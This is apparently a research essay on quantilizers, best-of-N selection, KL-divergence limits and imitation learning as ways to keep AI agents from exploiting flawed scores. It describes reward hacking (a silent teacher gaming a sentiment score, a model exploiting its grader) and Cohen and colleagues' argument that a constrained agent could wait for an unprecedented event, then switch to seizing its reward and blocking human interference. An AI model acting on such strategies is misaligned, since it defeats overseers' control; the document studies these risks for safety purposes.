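The true cost could be far lower than these bounds, because a larger R might allow a much smaller δ. Suppose people split evenly between two options and an imitator chooses them 69.1% and 30.9% of the time. Its total variation distance is 0.191, but it is never more than 1.4 times as likely as people to choose either option, so δ can be zero. At q = 0.2, its cost bound is about seven times the human cost, or 0.000007. Another imitator could have the same distance because it gives 19.1% of its probability to an option that people never choose. Raising R doesn't reduce its δ, so its bound stays at 0.96. A designer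 can't tell from an average distance which of these two imitators they have. They would need the human and model probabilities of each option, including the ones people almost never choose.

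## What happens when a quantilizer selects among the imitator's samples

How often an agent takes the actions that its imitator gets wrong depends on how well those actions score and on how many samples the agent compares.

### Drawing samples and keeping the best

Nobody can score every plan a language model might write, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing many actions (N) from the imitator M, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. Engineers call this procedure best-of-N.

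Best-of-N can return only an action it has drawn. The chance that an action a appears at least once in N draws is at most N times its probability, so

probability that best-of-N returns a ≤ N × M(a).

Sriraman and Block use the same fact in their proofs. It implies that the agent's expected cost is at most N times the imitator's, which is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If M also satisfies the condition with R and δ, the agent's expected cost is at most N(R × (expected cost under H) + δC).

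A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same cap as best-of-100, but it always acts from the top 1% of M, while best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time. In 37% of batches, none of the 100 samples comes from the top 1%. If no two actions have the same score, the action that best-of-100 returns ranks 0.99% from the top on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 has almost the same average rank, but its cost bound is 50 times the imitator's cost instead of 100 times.

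A designer can get closer to an exact quantilizer by drawing more samples and choosing at random among the best of them. For q = 0.01, the agent might draw 10,000 samples and pick one of the top 100. The cap still holds exactly, because a appears 10,000 × M(a) times on average and each copy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection. The agent's choice falls outside the true top 1% about 12% of the time with 1,000 samples and 4% of the time with 10,000. Sriraman and Block state that the total variation distance from the exact quantilizer is at most 1/N, but it can be much larger, as these figures show. Their proof does support a limit of 1/N on the loss in win rate, as judged by the score.

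They arrived at this procedure by looking for the policy with the highest expected score after a penalty on its E-gamma divergence from the model, the measure that gives the smallest δ for a given R. The solution was to sample from the top part of the model's distribution, exactly as a quantilizer does, although they had not started from quantilizers. With q fixed, extra samples only approximate the top q fraction more precisely, whereas in best-of-N they also strengthen the selection.

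Sampling takes a lot of computation for the selection it provides. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* measures selection in bits, where each bit halves the fraction of the distribution the agent keeps. Best-of-1,000 provides about 10 bits, and an eleventh would take another 1,000 samples. The post concludes that a larger model with more training would probably be a better use of the computation.

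### How often selection returns a mistake

Suppose spurious actions make up 0.1% of M and score higher than everything else. Best-of-N returns a spurious action whenever its batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. An exact quantilizer returns one with probability 0.001/q, or always if q is 0.001 or less.

| N | Best-of-N returns a spurious action | Quantilizer with q = 1/N does |
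|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% |

Best-of-N looks safer at N = 1,000 only because it selects less exactly. Its chance of a mistake passes 50% at 693 samples. To keep that chance below 1% at N = 1,000, the designer would need spurious mass of no more than about 0.001%.

These figures assume that every spurious action outscores every human one. More generally, let s be the spurious mass and t the fraction of it that falls in the top q of M by score. The quantilizer takes a spurious action with probability ts/q. With s = 0.1% and q = 0.01, this is 10% if all the spurious mass is in the top 1%, and 5% if half of it is. If only 1% of it is there, the probability is 0.1%, the same as for the imitator. If t is smaller than that, the quantilizer takes spurious actions less often than the imitator does.

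### When mistakes score well

In many systems the score comes from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what happens when this network is accurate on average but wrong about some responses. Let ε² be its mean squared error on the base model's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most a constant times

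K ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²),

provided N is large enough relative to K. Here K is the average likelihood ratio between the comparison policy and the base model, taken over the comparison policy's responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a response the reward model overrates.

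A low average error gives little protection against this. Suppose the reward model is right except on 0.1% of responses, which it rates at 1 although they are worth 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.001, but if no other response is rated 1, best-of-1,000 returns one of the overrated responses 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues also proved that for some problems the shortfall does grow in proportion to √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof uses responses that the base model rarely produces and the reward model overrates.

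Their experiments show how much the result of selection depends on the score. They drew 8,192 answers per question from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and kept the one that a reward model rated highest. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a single random answer.

| Reward model | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Math and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced math (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
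| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Selecting with the OASST reward model lowered the language model's accuracy on grade-school math. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, but by barely more than the reported error of ±5.5. Selecting with any of the other three reward models raised accuracy on every test, so wrong answers must have been less common among the high-scoring samples than in the model's output as a whole.

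A better score therefore removes mistakes that fail at the task, but not actions that succeed at it and do harm that the score leaves out. In the stock-market example, starting a panic makes the most money, so a perfectly accurate estimate of profit would still rank it first. If the imitator starts panics more often than people do, improving the profit estimate won't correct that.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They measured a reward model by how often it misjudges which of two typical responses is better, and the selected response by its win rate. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They explain that the constructions behind the earlier negative result barely affect the win rate, because they change the reward on only a small set of improbable responses. But cost may come mostly from such responses,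 so the optimality result doesn't extend to cost. Even by win rate, best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this decline in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using OASST to select among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute this to larger batches containing more atypical answers, some of which score well because of surface features such as formatting.

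Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network on the language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the score, because that error is large for unusual answers. Accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1% on grade-school math and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, although the network had seen only grade-school math in training. Ranking by the network's error alone raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard further, to 22.1%.

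A quantilizer could use the same correction without weakening its cost bound, since the correction changes only how the actions are ranked. But Yu and colleagues define "typical" by the language model's own output. A network trained that way might penalize a mistake the imitator makes once in 100,000 samples, but would probably accept one it makes once in 100. Training the network on records of human actions instead would bring the penalty closer to the designer's goal of avoiding actions that are unusual for people.

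Huang and colleagues changed the selection rule instead. In place of a sharp cutoff, their method gives each response a weight that rises in a straight line with its score above a threshold λ:

Q(a) = M(a) × max(0, (score − λ)/β).

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β spreads the choice over more responses. When β is small compared with the maximum score, no response becomes more than about (maximum score)/β times as probable as under M, so this method also has a cost bound. A KL penalty of the same weight can multiply a probability by an exponential of that ratio. With the best β for each test, the method turned OASST's 5.6% loss on grade-school math into a 0.9% gain, which is within its reported error.

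### Carey's experiments

In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tested quantilization, without any imitation of people, in a small grid world where some squares reported a false reward. An ordinary learning agent settled on one of these squares, with an average reported reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizing agent had a similar reported reward and a much higher, though more variable, true reward.

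Carey added human demonstrations in 2019. He changed the score in three simulated environments so that it no longer matched the real objective.

| Environment | Score given to the agent | True objective | Human trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
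| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car games by hand. For Hopper, Carey credits 1,462 trajectories to himself and 2,273 to a student volunteer. These add up to 100 fewer than his stated total. The pinball games came from an existing dataset.

Carey ranked the human trajectories by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network on those by behavior cloning. He compared this network with one that imitated all the trajectories and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score. He ran five random seeds and plotted results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although he gives the range as 0.125 to 0.5 in the text.

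The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three environments. The car that maximized its score stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation than Carey's abstract suggests. The hopper with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q made little difference, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two environments.

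The theory would have predicted a different order. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden part of the objective there could lower the true score but not raise it. Hopper did best because people who leaned forward also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of demonstrations by lean were good ones.

Carey names two sources of error that could undermine the guarantees. The method relies on samples, and the trained network only approximates the behavior of the trajectories it learned from. His Hopper agent also did not sample its actions. The network predicted whether a player would push each joint backward, leave it alone or push it forward, and the agent applied the average of those predictions. If players push a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the agent leaves it still, though no player did that. The imitator that steers straight at an obstacle makes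 the same averaging error.

The experiments support quantilization as a way to avoid gaming a bad score. They don't test the cost bound, because Carey compared average performance and didn't estimate how often the agents took actions the players rarely or never took.

### Robots that choose among sampled actions

Later robotics work uses best-of-N to improve policies learned by imitation. In the usual arrangement, which *DiVeR* (2026) describes, the policy proposes N short sequences of movements at each decision, a learned verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that extra samples help only if the system can tell which candidate is most likely to advance the task.

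Some of these scores favor human-like actions by design. *RoboMonkey* (2025) trains its verifier on pairs of sampled actions, labeling the one closer to the human demonstrator's action as better. If the verifier learns this well, spurious actions get low scores and selection reduces imitation error. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) instead uses a signal derived from the policy's own confidence, and reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots. That signal adds no new information about human behavior, so a mistake the policy makes confidently could still get a high score.

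A score that measures only resemblance to people can correct an imitator's mistakes, but it can't direct the agent to a goal. To do that, a quantilizer's score has to favor results that people achieve only sometimes, so the imitator's mistakes can rank highly.

*RoboMonkey* also uses a shortcut that would break the best-of-N cap. It samples a few actions from the policy, fits a bell curve to their movements and rotations, and draws the candidates from that curve. This saves computation, but a candidate can be far more probable under the curve than under the policy. As in the example of drivers steering around an obstacle, a single bell curve can put many candidates between two clusters of the policy's actions. The cap of N then applies to the curve's probabilities rather than the policy's, so the designer would also have to compare the curve with human behavior.

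### Selecting before learning or after it

Most of these systems train an imitator and then select among its samples. Carey instead selected among human trajectories and then trained the imitator, which changes how much imitation error matters.

Let H_q be the distribution of the top-scoring fraction q of human behavior. It contains only things people did, and H_q(A) is at most H(A)/q for every set of actions A. Suppose a network P learns to imitate H_q with errors that satisfy P(A) ≤ R × H_q(A) + δ. Then

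expected cost under P ≤ (R/q) × expected cost under H + δC.

When selection comes after learning, the bound is instead

(R × expected cost under H + δC)/q.

Selecting first leaves the δ term undivided by q, because nothing searches the trained network's output for high-scoring mistakes.

The designer needs a network only to handle situations that differ from the recorded ones. If the situation never changed, the agent could pick one of the top 1% of human records at random and repeat it. This would satisfy the cap relative to H itself, averaged over the records the designer might have collected, by the same counting argument as for the top 100 of 10,000 samples.

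The disadvantage is that the network learns from only a fraction q of the data. At q = 0.01, Carey's Hopper network learned from about 38 trajectories. The same q would leave 9 for Mountain Car and about 4 for pinball. With so few examples, δ is likely to be larger, and which order is better depends on how much larger. The next table uses the earlier figures of q = 0.01, R = 2, C = 1 and a human expected cost of 0.000001, and assumes that an imitator trained on all the data has δ = 0.0001.

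| Method | δ | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|
| Select after learning | 0.0001 | 0.0102 |
| Select before, δ doesn't depend on the amount of data | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Select before, δ proportional to 1/√(number of records) | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Select before, δ proportional to 1/(number of records) | 0.01 | 0.0102 |

Selecting first gives the better bound whenever δ shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of records. This comparison assumes that the best 1% of human behavior is no harder to learn than the rest and that R stays the same, but neither assumption is certain with 38 examples.

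Selecting first also favors lucky games. In Mountain Car, each game starts at a slightly different position, so a player who starts further right has a higher score before doing anything. A network can copy the moves from the best games but not their starting positions. If the starts matter, its behavior may differ from H_q even when it predicts every move well. The designer can reduce this problem by ranking only games with similar starts, but this leaves fewer games to rank.

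Selecting before learning also requires a score for every human record, and q can't be smaller than one record's share of the dataset. An agent that selects after learning can use a smaller q by drawing more samples, but it then depends more on the imitator's rarest outputs.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an approach that keeps all the data. If every record includes its score, the designer can train a model to predict actions given the score, then sample from it conditional on a score in the top 5%. A perfect model would reproduce H_q for q = 0.05. An imperfect model's errors could still be concentrated on high scores, making them up to 20 times as common there as in the model overall. But the model learns which actions go with high scores from the scores people earned, and the agent never ranks actions the model generated.

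Another commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered output of the first. This saves computation at run time because the agent doesn't need to draw hundreds of samples for each decision, but it doesn't have the advantage of selecting first. The filter has already picked out the first model's high-scoring mistakes, and the second model learns them as normal behavior. The second model's cost bound includes the first model's δC/q multiplied by the second model's R, plus a term for the second model's spurious mass.

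## Unfamiliar situations, where the imitator cannot rule actions out

More records of human behavior make an imitator more accurate in the situations they cover, but they help much less in situations that have never come up. A careful imitator has to allow for many actions in those situations, including some the person would never take, and an optimizer can pick whichever of them scores best. Cohen and colleagues formalized this argument in a theorem about agents that limit their KL divergence from an imitator. The theorem doesn't mention quantilizers, but a step in its proof also applies to them.

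### A weighted mixture of models of the human

The theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, which starts with a set of candidate models of the person and a weight for each. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. To predict the next action, it takes the weighted average of the models' predictions.

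Suppose an imitator has three candidate models of a trader, who then goes ten Fridays without selling. The starting weights are made up.

| Candidate model | Starting weight | Weight after ten Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: never sells on a Friday | 0.900 | 0.9988 |
| Switching: the same, until an emergency closes the exchange; then borrows heavily and bets everything | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Restless: sells on half of all Fridays | 0.099 | 0.0001 |

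The restless model gave each quiet Friday a probability of one half, so its weight fell by a factor of 1,024 relative to the steady model's. The switching model made the same predictions as the steady model, so the ratio of their weights did not change, and another thousand quiet Fridays would not change it. If an emergency then closes the exchange for the first time, the imitator borrows and bets everything with a probability of about 0.0011, even if the trader would never do so.

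Cohen and colleagues use a much larger collection, which contains every model a computer program can express. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor. The imitator learns from a history in which trusted humans choose the first k actions and an agent chooses the rest.

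### Theorem 1, step by step

The agent maximizes a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards. U is imperfect, so the designers don't want the agent to get close to its maximum. They hope to prevent this by limiting the KL divergence between the agent and the imitator over the agent's whole lifetime.

Let E be an event that has never happened. The paper's example is reaching a point where the next action will probably send an email to the White House. For each candidate model, the proof constructs a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy that nearly maximizes U.

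The variant's program is only slightly longer than the original's. It doesn't have to list the actions of the high-scoring policy, because it can contain instructions to search for one. The number of extra bits is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something. The target is a number that tells the search when a policy scores well enough to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If U just adds up rewards, K(U) is very small. The target is harder to interpret, but the designer of the proof is free to choose a convenient one, perhaps at some cost in utility.

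Each variant therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. Because E has never happened, variant and original have made the same predictions about every recorded action, and this ratio is unchanged when E occurs. The original models' weights add up to 1, so the variants together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). They all now recommend the same policy, π*. For every sequence of actions that could follow,

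M(sequence) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π*(sequence).

Taking logarithms gives KL(π*||M) ≤ Δ ln 2, or about 0.69 nats for each bit of Δ. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof does.) An agent with a KL budget larger than this can follow π*.

The penalty is low because the agent incurs it only once. In the trader example, borrowing and betting everything after the closure adds a penalty of ln(1/0.0011), or about 6.8 nats. The imitator then conditions on that action. The steady model gave the action zero probability, so its weight falls to zero and the switching model's weight rises to nearly 1. The imitator now assigns high probability to reckless bets, so further ones add almost no penalty.

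The agent can also save its budget, because imitating M exactly uses none of it. If its task isn't urgent, the agent can behave normally until something simple and unprecedented happens, then use the whole budget on the switch.

To conclude from the theorem that π* is harmful, we must also assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the only way to secure it permanently is to take control of the reward signal and keep people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for very capable agents and cite earlier theoretical work in support. Under that assumption, the agent could act in ways the demonstrators never would, whatever the training data contained.

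### Why more data helps so slowly

The limit on KL does not depend directly on k, the number of human actions in the training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unseen. Once the records show what the trader did during an emergency closure, the switching model in the table loses its weight if its prediction was wrong. An optimizer must then rely on some other event that hasn't happened yet, which may take more bits to describe.

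Proposition 2 states that, as time t passes, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only one kind of event, the arrival of a particular time step. Most large numbers need long descriptions, but some, such as 10 to the power of 1,000, have very short ones, so at any time t, some later time step is unusually easy to describe.

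The complexity of the simplest future event eventually grows more slowly than ln(ln t), which rises only from 3.3 to 4.0 as t goes from a trillion to a trillion trillion. A developer who hoped to allow a larger KL budget after collecting more data would therefore gain almost nothing in the long run.

The paper compares the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. The recent one is harder to describe, but not by much given how long you have lived in between. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that none of the data contains.

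### Limiting total variation distance instead

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, an alternative measure of closeness, is much worse. According to their Theorem 2, if an agent maximizes utility subject to a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more probable than under the base policy are ones that maximize the flawed utility. This is true even if the base policy matches the trusted humans perfectly.

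Total variation distance counts a shift of probability the same whichever action receives it, however rare that action was. Suppose the stock-market example had a sixth action that scored 11 and that no person would ever take. With a limit of 0.05, the agent would move 0.05 of probability from leaving the portfolio alone to the sixth action. A quantilizer built on true human probabilities would never take that action, and neither would an agent with a finite limit on its KL divergence from those probabilities.

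KL divergence is the better safeguard when the base policy gives bad actions a probability of exactly zero. But a Bayesian imitator can't justify giving an action zero probability in a situation it has never seen.

### The silent teacher

In the paper's experiment described earlier, an agent playing a teacher learned to leave many of its turns blank. The experiment also tests how an agent uses a KL budget. Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and a separate sentiment model scored each one between 0 and 1. An episode ended at 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

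Cohen and colleagues first applied the usual fixed penalty per unit of KL. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the episode. After each token, the remaining budget fell by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that token to Mixtral's. They raised the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training.

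Three agents were trained with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others and was discarded as insufficiently optimized.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, so a conversation in which both sides stay silent collects a steady reward. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget on the first few replies. By then silence was the pattern in the transcript, and Mixtral predicted that it would continue. These agents also switched once from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the episode. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

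GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows which teacher it chose and how often, with 95% margins of error between 2.2 and 5.1 percentage points.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

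A larger KL budget made the teacher worse and simpler. Spreading the budget over a longer conversation didn't help. The researchers retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL over an episode instead of the average per token.

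These results support two parts of the theory. Mixtral hadn't ruled out a simple behavior that teachers presumably almost never show, and the agent could make that behavior dominant for a modest penalty. But the paper says explicitly that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument. Silence probably does maximize this reward, but that isn't why it's simple, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple. Mixtral and the training process were also too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. The agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and its behavior was rude at worst.

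### What the theorem implies for a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach but prove nothing about it. What follows is an inference from the inequality in their proof, which limits the probability of each sequence, not just an average.

Suppose a quantilizer selects whole plans from a Bayesian imitator after an unprecedented event. Let w be the total weight of the models that switch to an unwanted plan, and assume no other model gives that plan any probability. If people would never follow the plan, w is spurious mass that more data about ordinary situations won't reduce. If the plan also scores highest, the quantilizer chooses it with probability w/q, as with any other spurious mass.

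A KL limit is less strict than quantilization. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its imitator is at most ln(1/q), but an agent required only to stay within that limit can use all of it to make a single plan more likely. The next table compares the two for w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

| q | KL limit, ln(1/q) | Quantilizer follows the plan | Agent with that KL limit could follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
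| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 0.001% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 0.01% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 nats | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2⁻²⁰ or less | 13.9 nats or more | 100% | 100% |

At q = 0.01, the unwanted plan is about 4,000 times less likely under the hard cap than it could be under the KL limit. This advantage shrinks as q approaches w, and below w the cap gives no protection against this plan. A designer can't fix the problem by measuring how closely the agent follows the imitator, because the agent already satisfies its cap exactly.

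Whether q is ever likely to be that small depends on Δ, which nobody has measured for a real system. If Δ were 800 bits, the size of a hundred characters of ordinary program text, the switching models would be guaranteed a weight of only about 10⁻²⁴¹, and no practical quantilizer that makes one selection would be at risk from them. The KL cost would be 555 nats, far more than the budgets in the experiment, though an agent with a long lifetime might well accumulate that much.

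However, an imitator can give an unwanted plan more than the guaranteed minimum weight, and many different unwanted plans can score well at once. The silent teacher is an example, since changing Mixtral's behavior took no more than 20 nats (29 bits). With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that ranked whole conversations could have made silent ones at most 100 times as common as under Mixtral.

### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

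No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many candidate programs and some never finish running. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm unrealistic and say this is the main limitation of their negative results. They defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and take its failure as a warning about systems that come closer to it. An appendix extends the result to computable approximations, but only in the limit of unlimited computation, so it doesn't determine how weak the constraint is for any particular approximation.

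The argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. It also applies to the three-model trader example, and to any imitator that gives some weight to a switch in behavior after a new event. A designer could leave out models that switch, but people do change their behavior abruptly when something new happens, as when a fire alarm goes off. To exclude only the wrong switches, the designer would have to know how people would behave in situations that have never occurred.

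A stronger objection is that neural networks may not spread their probability in unfamiliar situations as a Bayesian would. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes imitators that predict a movement as a bell curve. The curve can become extremely narrow in situations far from the demonstrations, which puts nearly all the probability on a small range of movements with little evidence to support them.

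With such an imitator, the KL limit becomes too tight instead of too loose. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centers m apart, the KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). If the centers differ by 1 degree, the divergence is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 degree and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01 degrees. The penalty therefore keeps the agent close to the imitator's prediction, which may be poor. A quantilizer built on the same imitator would have almost nothing else to select from, so it would also act on that prediction.

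*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* recommends an imitator whose uncertainty grows as it moves away from the data. That is good advice for an agent that has to learn, but it restores the condition that Theorem 1 relies on. An imitator that must always act can either commit to a guess or spread its probability over actions people would never take. Cohen and his coauthors propose an imitator that asks for help instead.

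Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, have also argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation without an optimizer is fairly safe. They describe candidate models that behave like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones as "curiously cumbersome" explanations of the data. Theorem 1 relies on models of exactly that kind, but the two claims are consistent because a cumbersome model still has some weight, though a low one. An agent that samples directly from the imitator will follow such a model about as rarely as its weight suggests, while an optimizer can seek it out. Cohen and Hutter also point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. That is a reason to expect a low probability of this outcome, but a quantilizer with a small enough q needs the probability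 to be lower still.

### Later evidence on KL limits

Cohen and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2025. Later work addresses how well KL limits restrain language models, but it doesn't test the paper's claim about unprecedented events.

In ordinary training, developers use a KL penalty with a fixed weight, β, instead of setting a KL budget. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is spread over the tokens, while the reward usually arrives at the end. An agent trained this way will accept any departure that gains enough reward to outweigh the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set β to 0.001. At that weight, a gain of 0.5 in reward would offset the penalty for up to 500 nats of KL divergence.

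A larger β can also keep the model from learning. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a penalty learned to exploit its grading program, and did so 49.8% of the time under the training prompt. Increasing the weight of a KL penalty suppressed this, but mostly by keeping the model from changing at all, and its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. Cohen and his coauthors had similar trouble with their fixed penalty.

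*ARMOR* found something similar in a math model. The researchers trained the model until just before its performance began to decline, used that version as the reference, and continued training with a penalty on KL(agent||reference). No setting kept training stable while still improving the model. The reference was the best version so far, not an imitator of people, so the result reflects the weakness of the penalty rather than imitation error.

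There is also evidence in favor of KL limits. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared agents trained on a flawed reward model with and without a KL penalty, and those with the penalty did much better. When the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, the agents did better without the penalty. A designer worried about what an imitator permits in new situations could therefore work on the score as well. For a quantilizer, giving unfamiliar plans low scores would keep many spurious ones out of the top fraction q, though only those detected as unfamiliar.

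The scale at which behavior looks human also matters. A contributor to the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty mostly constrains individual sentences, so it keeps a model from writing gibberish but still lets it write several natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. The opening post gives a more optimistic view, suggesting that training methods which change a model's action probabilities as little as possible make bizarre strategies less likely unless similar ones have already succeeded. But it also notes that a small change in action probabilities isn't the same as a small change in outcome probabilities.

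## Long tasks, where small errors accumulate

An imitator can also create unfamiliar situations for itself. In a task with many steps, each action changes the state in which the imitator takes the next one. One action that no person would have taken can lead to a state absent from the human data. The imitator predicts human behavior less reliably there, so it is more likely to make another error. Researchers call this compounding error.

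Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed small errors accumulating in two video games. In a racing game, a simple model learned to steer a kart by copying a human driver. The track floated in space, and the kart kept falling off however many laps the model learned from. The laps were nearly identical, so they contained few examples of a driver recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the imitator copied a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the program's play contained no examples of getting away from one.

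### Error that grows with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Then

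expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The imitator follows the same path as the demonstrator until its first mistake. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, its error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. After the mistake, the data don't constrain what it does, so in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The extra cost is at most the sum of ε_t(T − t + 1) over all steps, which is at most T²ε.

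For T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10. It would be at most 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. The worst case is when all the mistakes come at the first step and ruin everything after it. If the error rate is the same at every step, the extra cost is at most about 5. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which the model works from its own previous output. With these figures, the model makes 4.7 mistakes on average.

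The same reasoning gives a δ for the cost bound. The chance that the imitator ever leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε, so the condition with R and δ holds for whole trajectories with R = 1 and δ = Tε. This is also true for people whose behavior varies, if ε is the average total variation distance per step. The maximum cost C is T, so a quantilizer that selects once among whole trajectories has a cost bound of

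(human expected cost + T²ε)/q.

At q = 0.01, the error term is 1,000, ten times the task's maximum cost. To reduce δ/q to 1%, the designer would need an ε of one in a million.

### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to collect the missing data. The developer first trains an imitator on ordinary demonstrations, then lets it act and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would take there. The developer adds the labeled states to the dataset, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats.

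The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Let ε now be the imitator's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε. To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the imitator act for one more step adds at most u times its chance of a mistake at that step, and summing over all T steps gives the bound.

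If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the limit for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behavior cloning's. The model must also be able to match the expert across all the states DAgger collects, and training takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

In the racing game, the DAgger imitator stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. An earlier method that mixed several policies still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

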